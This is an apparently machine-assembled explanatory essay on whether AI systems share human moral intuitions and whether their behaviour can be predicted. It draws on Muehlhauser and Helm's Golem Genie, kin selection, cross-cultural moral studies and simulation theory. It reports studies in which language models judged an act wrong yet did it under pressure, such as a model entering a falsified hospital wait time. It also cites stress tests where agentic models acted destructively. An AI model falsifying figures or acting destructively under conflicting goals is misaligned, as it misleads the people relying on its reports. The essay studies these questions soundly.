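# Whether AI systems share human moral intuitions and how far their behaviour can be anticipated

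## The argument and the terms it uses

People can usually anticipate easily what others will do, partly because they find the same things right and wrong. Since at least 1960, writers on AI have asked whether machines share those judgements, and whether anyone could predict the behaviour of machines that do not. The subject draws on moral psychology, ethics and the theory of search and optimisation. Researchers can now also study it experimentally, by asking AI systems moral questions and then observing how the same systems behave.

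Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrated the older worry with a thought experiment in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They asked readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in fifty years. The reader must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce with great precision throughout the universe, forever. If the reader has none ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm called it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows orders to the letter, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

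The moral theories that Muehlhauser and Helm tried on the genie had terrible results. If the genie has to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each in an endless loop of the same experience. If it has to minimise human suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If it has to satisfy human desires, the easiest way is to rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm conceded that they could not show that every moral theory fails like this. They attributed the failures to two properties of the genie: it is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects, and it acts only on what its instructions precisely specify.

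The same orders would be fairly safe with a person. A hospital director who tells a nurse to reduce suffering on a ward does not add that the patients should stay alive. The nurse would find killing them abhorrent and probably would never think of it. People can give each other short instructions because the listener already takes for granted most of what the speaker leaves out. Muehlhauser and Helm described this "common sense" as a set of complex psychological adaptations that humans have and an artificial mind may lack. Folklore has many stories about the resulting gap between a wish as stated and the wish as intended. *AIs as Modern Genies*, on the blog Schneier on Security, collects examples from the golem of Prague back to Tithonus, who received immortality without youth.

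### Five premises and a conclusion

The genie is fiction, and its literal-mindedness is a stipulation. The argument behind it needs neither. It runs as follows.

1. Human moral intuitions come from a particular evolutionary and cultural history, and people share the intuitions because they share the history.
2. People anticipate one another largely by relying on those intuitions.
3. A mind without that history would not arrive at them by reasoning alone.
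4. Training does not reliably supply them.
5. A strong optimiser, meaning a system that is very good at finding whatever scores highest on some measure, considers options far beyond those that people think of.

Conclusion: nobody can anticipate the behaviour of such a mind by asking what a person would do.

The first four premises depend on one another. If people predict each other by consulting shared intuitions, the method should fail on anything that lacks them. To apply this to machines, the argument has to rule out the ways they might acquire those intuitions. Someone who thinks training provides them therefore has a reply to this part of the argument, even if premise 1 is true. Premise 5 is more independent. A system with roughly human intuitions might still find a plan that no person had ever considered, and an observer who asked "what would I do?" would not think of the plan, let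 alone judge it.

The Golem Genie is mainly an argument against another possible route, which is to program the right values in directly. The philosopher John Danaher made the division between the two routes explicit in a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In a top-down approach the programmer writes the values or rules into the machine, while in a bottom-up approach, which premise 4 addresses, the machine learns them case by case.

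Danaher also extracted a different argument from the same chapter, which is easy to confuse with the one above. A being vastly more powerful than humanity, with goals that contradict humanity's own, would probably bring doom, and a superintelligent machine would probably be such a being, so it would probably bring doom. This argument is about danger, while the five premises are about whether a system's behaviour can be anticipated. A system may be harmless even if its behaviour is baffling, and people may be able to foresee what a lethal system will do.

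The conclusion rules out only one method of prediction, the one people use on each other. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an artificial mind could have goals that look bizarre to any human, but that predicting its behaviour "need not be intractable".

### Who advanced it

The fifth premise is the oldest. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. He cited a checkers program that reweighted its own strategy in the light of past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen. Wiener expected disaster wherever people couple "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" and communicate the purpose incompletely. He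 did not trace this foreignness to evolution or to moral intuition. He worried most about speed, because a machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came closest to making the whole argument in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, an August 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences. He treated the brain as a search process that produces options its owner ranks highly and never formulates most of the others. The ranking depends on the process that does the choosing, so a different process will search in a different order, and someone who consults their own brain to predict it is running the wrong search.

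His example was natural selection. Some biologists before 1966 expected predators to restrain their breeding so as not to exhaust their prey, roughly as a sensible tribe might agree to do in a shortage. When Michael J. Wade created the conditions for selection between groups of *Tribolium* beetles in the laboratory, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. The case shows clearly how looking for solutions the way a human would can mislead a scientist. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system, unlike natural selection, may have learned a great deal from people.

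Bostrom illustrated the first and third premises by describing a space of all possible minds. Human minds form a small, tight cluster in this space, so that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. He combined this picture with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its particular moves in order to build something that played better than they did.

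Muehlhauser and Helm added the fourth premise in reply to researchers who had proposed that a machine could learn ethics from examples. They argued that the machine might learn a coincidental pattern in the examples, and that a superintelligent machine would create circumstances unlike any it had trained on. They repeated a well-known story about an army project to train a network to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. It had learned to recognise shadows. The story illustrates how learning can go wrong, but as an anecdote about one small network it cannot establish how often that happens.

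All of these texts predate language models, the AI systems that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants or agents. Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a machine with an explicitly encoded goal, and they set aside machines that copy the human mind, such as brain emulations. A language model has no explicitly encoded goal and is not a copy of a brain, but most of its abilities come from training on human writing. Language models bear most directly on premise 4 and do not change the claims about people in premises 1 and 2.

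Some recent versions of the argument have changed accordingly. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, replaces the literal-minded machine that misunderstands its instructions with an AI that takes strange actions nobody asked for, as a complex consequence of its training.

### Intuition, reasoning, emotion and theory

A moral intuition is a quick judgement that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning. This definition follows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology* (2007) describes an evaluative feeling that appears in consciousness without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn an inference. Most people have such a reaction to the thought of sticking a pin into a child's hand. Moral reasoning is the slower, less emotional process of consciously working through information about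 people and their actions to reach a judgement.

An experiment by Haidt and Thalia Wheatley separates the two. They hypnotised subjects to feel a flash of disgust on reading an ordinary word, "take" for half of them and "often" for the rest. The subjects then read short stories. In one, which contained no wrongdoing, a student council president named Dan chooses discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. A third of the subjects whose version contained their trigger word said that Dan had done something wrong to some degree, while none of the others did. A few invented reasons for the judgement they had already made, such as that Dan was "a popularity-seeking snob". Most subjects who felt the disgust overrode it, so an intuition can influence a judgement without determining it.

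Emotion is closely related to intuition but distinct from it. Haidt classed moral intuition as a kind of cognition that processes information and usually carries feeling with it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex who kept their intelligence and their explicit knowledge of right and wrong but lost the normal flashes of feeling. They made much worse decisions in their lives. Evidently, knowing what people count as wrong is not enough to make someone decide as others do.

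Nobody knows whether a language model is conscious or feels anything, so on a strict reading of Haidt's definition it might have no moral intuitions, however it behaved. The argument about prediction depends only on whether a system's verdicts and choices match those that human intuition produces.

A moral theory is a set of general principles meant to settle every case. Philosophers routinely test theories against intuitions, and Muehlhauser and Helm observed that every consistent set of principles so far seems to yield some conclusion that people find repugnant. A strict ethics of duty, for instance, might forbid someone to stop and save a car crash victim if doing so would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch. The Golem Genie asks for a theory because people can write down principles, but nobody has managed to write down the intuitions that expose the principles' faults.

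### Training, objectives and proxies

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of passages from a very large body of mostly human text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve later predictions. Post-training is any later training on examples, ratings or rewards that shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it answers politely or refuses a dangerous request.

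A system's objective is the quantity that its training or search increases. In pretraining, the objective is accuracy at predicting text, regardless of the writer's moral character. What people want is usually hard to measure, so developers use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. For example, people's ratings of a model's answers are a proxy for how good the answers are. If raters prefer confident mistakes to honest expressions of doubt, training on their ratings will produce more confident mistakes. Wiener gave a simpler example, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy. The objective was the number of bottles made, which is a good proxy for profit only while people are buying them.

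### Judging and acting

Whether an AI judges as people do and whether it acts on those judgements are separate questions. A system could pass every test of its judgement while its choices followed some other objective. A common reply to stories about genies is that a very intelligent machine would know what people meant, which may be right but answers only the first question.

When researchers ask language models directly, what the models call right and what they say they would do often agree. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about witnessing a crime, with a culprit who ranged from a stranger to a family member. The prompts asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it?" The models nearly always called reporting right but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when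 the culprit was close to them. Their answers about their own conduct followed their moral judgements rather than their predictions about people. These are only answers, given when the models had nothing to gain by lying. If they are a guide to what models do, an observer could predict a model's behaviour better from what people say is right than from what people would do.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing what is right and doing it widens sharply when models act autonomously. It cites stress tests in which models that scored well on moral judgement could act destructively under conflicting goals or social pressure.

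In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the gap between what a model judges right and what it does. A model received each of 248 scenarios in two separate calls. One call told the scenario as a story about somebody else and asked what that person should do, and the other put the model in that person's place. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average emergency wait, which is thirty-eight minutes. A wait below thirty would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when it was in Dana's place, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, about a fifth of the time, the model took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often in matched versions without the pressure.

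Part of the gap may arise because the model reasoned in writing before giving its judgement, but had to act by naming a single letter, without reasoning first. When it reasoned about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement. However, they moved towards the stated rule even in scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm an absent third party.

The tests detected no gap in three of the five models in the main comparison. Two of the five started from the same pretrained weights, Meta's Llama 3.1. The version that Meta post-trained showed the gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 post-trained, did not. These are small models, and the rates may not carry over to larger ones. But the contrast matters for premise 4, because it means that human-like judgements acquired in pretraining do not determine how a model will act.

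## How human moral intuitions arose and how far people share them

According to premise 1, people share moral intuitions because they share an evolutionary and cultural history. Biologists and anthropologists can explain in some detail how such a history might lead people to help one another, repay favours and condemn those who do neither. They agree much less on how much of this people inherit and how much each child learns. A shared history also doesn't guarantee that people everywhere make the same moral judgments, so researchers have had to ask them.

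### Helping relatives

An animal that gives up food or safety to help another tends to leave fewer offspring, so genes that incline it to do so should become rarer. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained why helping relatives can be an exception. Relatives often carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that leads its carriers to help relatives can spread even though each act of help leaves the helper worse off. Biologists call this kin selection.

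Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If helping a full sibling costs 1 offspring and brings the sibling 3, then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the cost of 1, so genes for helping spread. For a half-sibling (r = 1/4) the same act is worth only 0.75, and for a first cousin (r = 1/8) only 0.375, so selection works against it.

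Animals cannot observe relatedness directly, so they rely on cues. In 2007, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found evidence that people judge whether someone is a sibling by how long they lived together in childhood and whether they saw their mother caring for the sibling as a baby. People with stronger cues did more for the sibling and judged incest between siblings more harshly. The incest finding connects estimates of genetic relatedness with a moral intuition.

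### Repaying favours

Kin selection cannot explain why people help those unrelated to them. In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection can favour such help if the recipient is likely to return it. Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

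Now suppose that after every round there is a chance w that the same two players meet again. One of them cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. The other player can cooperate throughout, with an expected total of

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

or defect at once, getting 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both plans yield 6 points. If w is 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting yields 14, but if w is 0.2, cooperating yields 3.75 and defecting yields 5.25. A defector gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 in each later round, so the threat works if the players can expect at least one more round on average.

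The calculation shows that cooperation can last, but not how it starts. Mutual defection can last too, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. Permanent retaliation is a poor policy where people make mistakes, since a single misunderstanding ends the relationship, and more forgiving strategies can do better. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) connects this kind of exchange with moral attitudes including trust, gratitude, revenge and the duty to make amends.

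### Choosing partners and punishing offenders

In the repeated game, players cannot change partners, but people often can. Suppose two hunters bring down an animal together and the stronger one keeps 70 per cent of the meat. If others nearby would share equally, the weaker hunter can go out with one of them next time, and the greedy one ends up with worse partners or none. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that this process, partner choice, produced the human sense of fairness. It would also explain why people take such an interest in one another's character, even that of people who have never harmed them.

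Neither leaving nor retaliating works well in a large group. If twenty people dig a ditch and one of them idles, the others cannot stop digging without losing the ditch. They can punish the idler instead, but punishing takes effort and invites revenge, so a person who digs but leaves the punishing to others does best.

In a comment on Curry and colleagues, the economist Herbert Gintis suggested that once hunting weapons let any man kill any other in his sleep, a group could punish even its strongest member with little risk, and leaders had to persuade people rather than overpower them. This is a conjecture about prehistory and hard to test. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd gave a more general explanation of why people keep punishing those who break norms. When nearly everyone obeys a norm, those who enforce it seldom have to act, so enforcement is a small burden. Even a weak tendency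 to copy the majority can then be enough to sustain the habit of punishing.

However, Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits anyone. If a group punishes people for eating a certain animal, its members do better by not eating it. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on Curry's article, cited the Indian norm against killing or eating cows, which they blamed for overgrazing and hunger. The example is disputed, since the anthropologist Marvin Harris had argued decades earlier that the norm made economic sense for farmers who depended on cattle for ploughing and milk. Boyd and Richerson's result doesn't depend on this example, though. If punishment can hold arbitrary norms in place, different groups can end up with different ones.

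### Inheriting norms from other people

Inheritance is cultural as well as genetic. Children copy the people around them, and they tend to favour successful people and do what most others do. A group whose norms help it keep the peace or win wars may grow, absorb its neighbours or be imitated by them. Norms can spread this way within a few generations, which is very fast compared with genetic change.

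Culture can also affect genes. Once groups punish people who break the local rules, those who learn the rules quickly and feel ashamed of breaking them will get into less trouble and may leave more offspring. Gintis attributes much of the human moral sense to this process, known as gene–culture coevolution. Gintis notes that other animals also live by rules, but they do not invent new rules and feel bound by them. On this account, people inherit a readiness to adopt norms and get most of the norms from society.

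Some philosophers think such origins give people reason to distrust their moral intuitions. This is a separate question from whether people share those intuitions.

### Rival accounts of what people inherit

Theorists disagree about how much moral content this history left in the human mind. Haidt, whose definition of moral intuition the previous section used, argues that people judge first and reason afterwards, largely to persuade others. This view is called social intuitionism because one person's arguments can change another's intuitions, even though people rarely argue themselves out of their own. It describes how people reach judgements, but a separate theory has to explain which intuitions they have.

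Moral foundations theory, developed by Haidt and colleagues, holds that people are born with a first draft of several moral concerns, which their culture then edits. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) lists five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A culture may build an elaborate ethics on purity and neglect authority, or the reverse. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari) describes a newer questionnaire that covers six foundations, because it divides fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* raises a broader doubt about whether any current list covers the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies.

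John Mikhail and Marc Hauser compare morality to language. Native speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. Mikhail and Hauser argue that people similarly analyse an action into its causes, intentions and effects without being aware of it, and then judge it by rules they could not put into words. They call this a universal moral grammar. Its best-known evidence is the trolley problem. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, but far fewer accept pushing a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops it, even though one person dies to save five in both cases. Many people who give these answers cannot say what justifies the difference.

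Curry's theory, morality as cooperation, starts from game theory. It holds that morality is the collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurrent problems of cooperation in social life. Curry and colleagues identify seven such solutions, which are helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. They include bravery and deference because rivals who display their strength, and give way to whoever is stronger, settle a conflict with less harm than rivals who fight. They criticise moral foundations theory for having no foundation for kinship, reciprocity, bravery or property, and for including purity, which they say has no clear connection with cooperation.

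The psychologist Paul Bloom replied that people everywhere moralise sex and the treatment of corpses, which counts against the cooperation theory. He argued that someone outraged at a man who has sex with a pig is not objecting to a failure to cooperate. Bloom also thought that the wrongness of hitting a person without cause might be more basic than anything on the list of seven. Curry and colleagues answered that harm has no fixed moral value, since people condemn battery but approve of punishment and self-defence, and that cooperation explains the difference. They conceded that sexual morality remains poorly understood.

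Some theorists attribute much less to biology. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that people learn the content of morality entirely from their culture and that moral universals are hard to find. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people inherit a general mechanism for acquiring norms.

All of these accounts allow for both inheritance and learning, so a mix of agreement and disagreement among people would not refute any of them outright. But they lead us to expect different patterns. If Mikhail and Hauser are right, the structure of moral judgement should be much the same everywhere. If Curry is right, the same broad values should appear everywhere, but their order of importance should vary. If Prinz is right, even the broad values should vary.

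### Seven values in sixty societies

Curry and colleagues tested their own expectation on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. They used a sample of 60 societies that earlier researchers had chosen to represent every region of the world and to limit Galton's problem. This problem arises because neighbouring societies borrow customs from each other, so ten similar neighbours may amount to only one piece of evidence. For each society in the sample, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages and the work of an ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language.

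The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from 603 sources and looked in each for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. They found 962 such signs, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good. The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded respect for property.

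| Behaviour that people considered good | Societies with evidence of it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 43 (72%) |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 (15%) |

The coders counted dividing resources only when it settled or prevented a dispute, and they left out much praise for sharing in general, so the low figure does not mean that most societies are indifferent to fairness. Gaps in the table often reflect a thin ethnographic record, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven values.

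The result of 961 out of 962 is less impressive than it looks, partly because the instructions told coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Two of the three coders had co-written the study, and before discussion the third, who did not know the hypothesis, agreed with them only moderately. The theory also leaves room for exceptions: people may condemn a form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally rob a bank together. The researchers explained the Chuuk case in the same way, and Bloom asked what finding would count against the theory. Still, the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval at all, never about which. The researchers were also looking for a society that considers it wrong to help one's family or return a favour, and they did not find one.

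Alfano, Cheong and Curry (*Moral universals*, 2024) extended the search to the whole archive, adding 196 societies. They listed words associated with each value and used a computer to count them. Again they found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences by region and way of life. But counting words is a cruder method than having trained people read the texts, and one of the people who chose the words was the theory's main proponent.

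These studies could not properly measure how strongly people hold the values or what they do when two values conflict. From reading the material, Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some seemed to put family before the group and others the reverse, and some insisted on revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. The philosopher David Wong gave an example of such a difference within a single tradition. Confucius and the later Confucian Xunzi both thought that sons owe their fathers loyalty and that theft is wrong. But Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

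### Whom to save

The Moral Machine is a website that tests how people resolve conflicts between values by asking what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each case the visitor chose between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal or swerving and killing three passengers, one of them a boy. The cases varied nine factors together, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, so that the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of survival.

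The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. Differences between demographic groups were small. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. When the researchers split them into two groups on each characteristic, both groups always leaned the same way. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

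Countries differed more, and the researchers found three clusters among the 130 with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one was mainly Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The closer a country was culturally to the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its respondents' answers tended to resemble those of Americans, with a correlation of 0.49.

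The clusters differ mostly in how much weight they give to preferences that point in the same direction. But the participants were a skewed group because, as Inside Science noted, they were volunteers who could afford internet access, not a carefully chosen sample. People who never go online may differ more from one another than those who do. A common intuition also does not determine what people accept on reflection. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between victims by age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

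The same website offered three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a person can divert the trolley onto a side track, and in Footbridge, they can push the large man. Unlike diverting the trolley in Switch, pushing the man uses his body as a means of stopping the trolley and requires physical force. The third version, Loop, helps to separate these two differences. Its side track leads back to the main one, so diverting the trolley saves the five only because the one worker's body stops it, but nobody has to push him.

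Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 in every country. On average across countries, 81 per cent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop, neither of which involves physical force, was small and seemed to vary less across countries as the samples got larger. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied considerably. This is roughly what one would expect if people everywhere distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect, as universal moral grammar implies, while culture affects how much they mind using physical force on someone. The inference is not secure, because many people find it hard to say whether the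 death in Loop is a means or a side effect.

Countries also differed in people's overall willingness to sacrifice one person, and partner choice may help explain the differences. Earlier experiments in Western countries had found that people who endorse the sacrifice are trusted less and are less likely to be chosen as partners. This penalty should matter most where people cannot easily replace their friends and partners. Awad and colleagues therefore compared countries on relational mobility, a measure of how freely people can form new relationships. In all three cases, fewer people endorsed the sacrifice where mobility was low, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. The correlations remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism, but they cover only 23 countries, and the Asian ones account for most of the effect. The sample was again unrepresentative,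 as the researchers estimated that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

Moral judgements can also change within a lifetime. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of sacrifice in cases like Footbridge has risen steadily over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Genetic change is too slow to explain this rise.

### How much intentions matter

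In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people everywhere judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accidental one. Psychologists had widely assumed that they do, based on evidence from industrialised countries. The researchers went to eight societies whose people live by hunting, herding or small-scale farming and cannot be reached through websites, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa in Fiji. For comparison, they also studied people in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

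The 322 participants heard short stories in which someone hits another person, poisons a village well, takes somebody's bag or eats a forbidden food. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation. Across all the societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale were 5 times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for breaking a food taboo, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

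Societies varied widely around these averages. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba or in Yasawa. In Yasawa, participants condemned people who poisoned a well by accident about as severely as people who did it on purpose. Anthropologists have reported norms in that part of the Pacific against speculating about what is in other people's minds, which may be part of the explanation. Each society contributed only about thirty people, and each person heard four stories, so the results for a single offence in a single society rest on very few answers and are less reliable than the contrast between whole societies.

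In another set of stories, the person had an excuse for hitting someone. Virtually every society, including Yasawa, treated self-defence and necessity as strong excuses. An example of necessity was hitting a bystander to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Yasawa therefore do take circumstances into account. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a good deal in Los Angeles but nothing in Yasawa. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely held the unusual belief that toughening people up is praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues concluded that reasons for action play some role everywhere, but that the role varies between societies. They suggested that the heavy Western emphasis on intention may have developed in the last few thousand years, perhaps because large societies need third parties to settle disputes by explicit standards of evidence.

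### Evidence from infants

Studies of infants might show which moral intuitions people are born with. Agreement between adults cannot show this, because adults in every society have had years of instruction. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When the experimenters offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The result suggested that people begin to evaluate others before anyone could have taught them to.

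Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating the hill experiment. The ManyBabies project, a collaboration between infant researchers, then ran a standard version of it in 37 laboratories, with more than 500 babies in the analysis. About half chose the helper, as they would by chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the project's report, concludes that the preference for the helper in this experiment is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or does not exist.

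Experiments using other scenes, taken together, still point to a modest preference. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a later analysis combining 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, estimates that 64 per cent preferred the character who helped, comforted or acted fairly. The analysis detected no bias towards publishing positive results, but larger studies found smaller effects, so the true figure may be lower. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, 2025) reports that even five-day-old babies looked longer at scenes of approaching and helping than at scenes of avoiding and hindering, provided that the figures were interacting socially.

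If these results hold up, babies are born with a slight bias towards helpful behaviour, or at least towards watching it. This bias is far from a moral intuition, because a baby who reaches for the helper may simply like it better, without any idea that hindering is wrong. The infant studies therefore give premise 1 limited support, and after the ManyBabies result they cannot show that people evolved to make particular moral judgements.

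### What "shared" can mean

The evidence from adults is better and supports a weak version of premise 1. Nearly everywhere, people approve of helping relatives and the group, returning favours, showing courage and respecting property, and they excuse violence in self-defence. Internet users in dozens of countries would rather save five people than one, and they are more reluctant to push a man to his death than to divert a trolley towards him.

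People agree much less about how much weight each consideration deserves, and in many real decisions the weights determine the verdict. Two people may agree that loyalty and honesty are both good and still disagree about whether to report a brother who steals. They may also disagree about whom a moral rule protects. The codebook for the 60 societies counted going to war for the group as a virtue. It also counted a ban on stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property, so a society could meet that standard even if it allowed stealing from strangers.

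People's moral judgments also vary with their interests, even within one culture. Smith and Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then had to divide their joint earnings. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other favoured an equal split. Each player endorsed the principle that would give them more money, although both principles are familiar to everyone.

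So "shared" in premise 1 can mean that people recognise the same kinds of reasons and mostly agree on whether each one makes an act better or worse, but it cannot mean that they reach the same verdicts. Someone from Los Angeles might badly misjudge how a Yasawan will treat an accidental poisoner, but would be right to expect anger about the poisoning and leniency towards a man who was defending himself.

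The claim that people share moral intuitions because they share ancestry is harder to defend. Common ancestry could explain the agreement, but people everywhere also have to raise children, divide food and live with neighbours, and some societies may have found the same solutions independently. Variation between societies and change between generations suggest that much of the rest of people's moral intuitions comes from culture. People learn that part from what others around them say and do, so a shared genetic history is not the only way to acquire it.

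## How people use their own intuitions to predict each other

Two people who agree about right and wrong still need a way to use that agreement to predict what somebody will do. According to premise 2, they do this largely by consulting their own intuitions. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether everyday prediction works this way, and the main rival account gives the predictor's own values a much smaller role.

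### Simulation and theory

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who shared a car to the airport and arrived half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight had left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and had left only five minutes before he arrived. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man would be more upset, and 96 per cent chose Mr Tees.

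The philosopher Alvin Goldman used the case of Mr Tees to support the simulation account, because few people can have learned a rule about near misses at airports. On this account, people imagine being in Mr Tees's place, notice how they react and attribute that reaction to him. To predict a decision, they pretend to have the other person's beliefs and wishes and see what they would decide. They need not know how their mind reaches the decision, just as engineers can learn how an aeroplane will fly by testing a model in a wind tunnel. But their mind has to resemble the other person's, as the model has to resemble the aeroplane.

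On the theory account, people instead hold general beliefs about how minds work and reason from them. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger et al., 2016) develops a version in which observers assume that others weigh rewards against drawbacks such as effort. If a woman walks past a bowl of oranges and climbs a tree for an apple, an observer can infer that she prefers apples, even if the observer hates apples.

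Only simulation depends on the predictor being similar to the person they are predicting. A theory has to be true of the other person, but the predictor does not have to share the values it describes. For example, an atheist can correctly expect a devout Muslim neighbour to fast during Ramadan.

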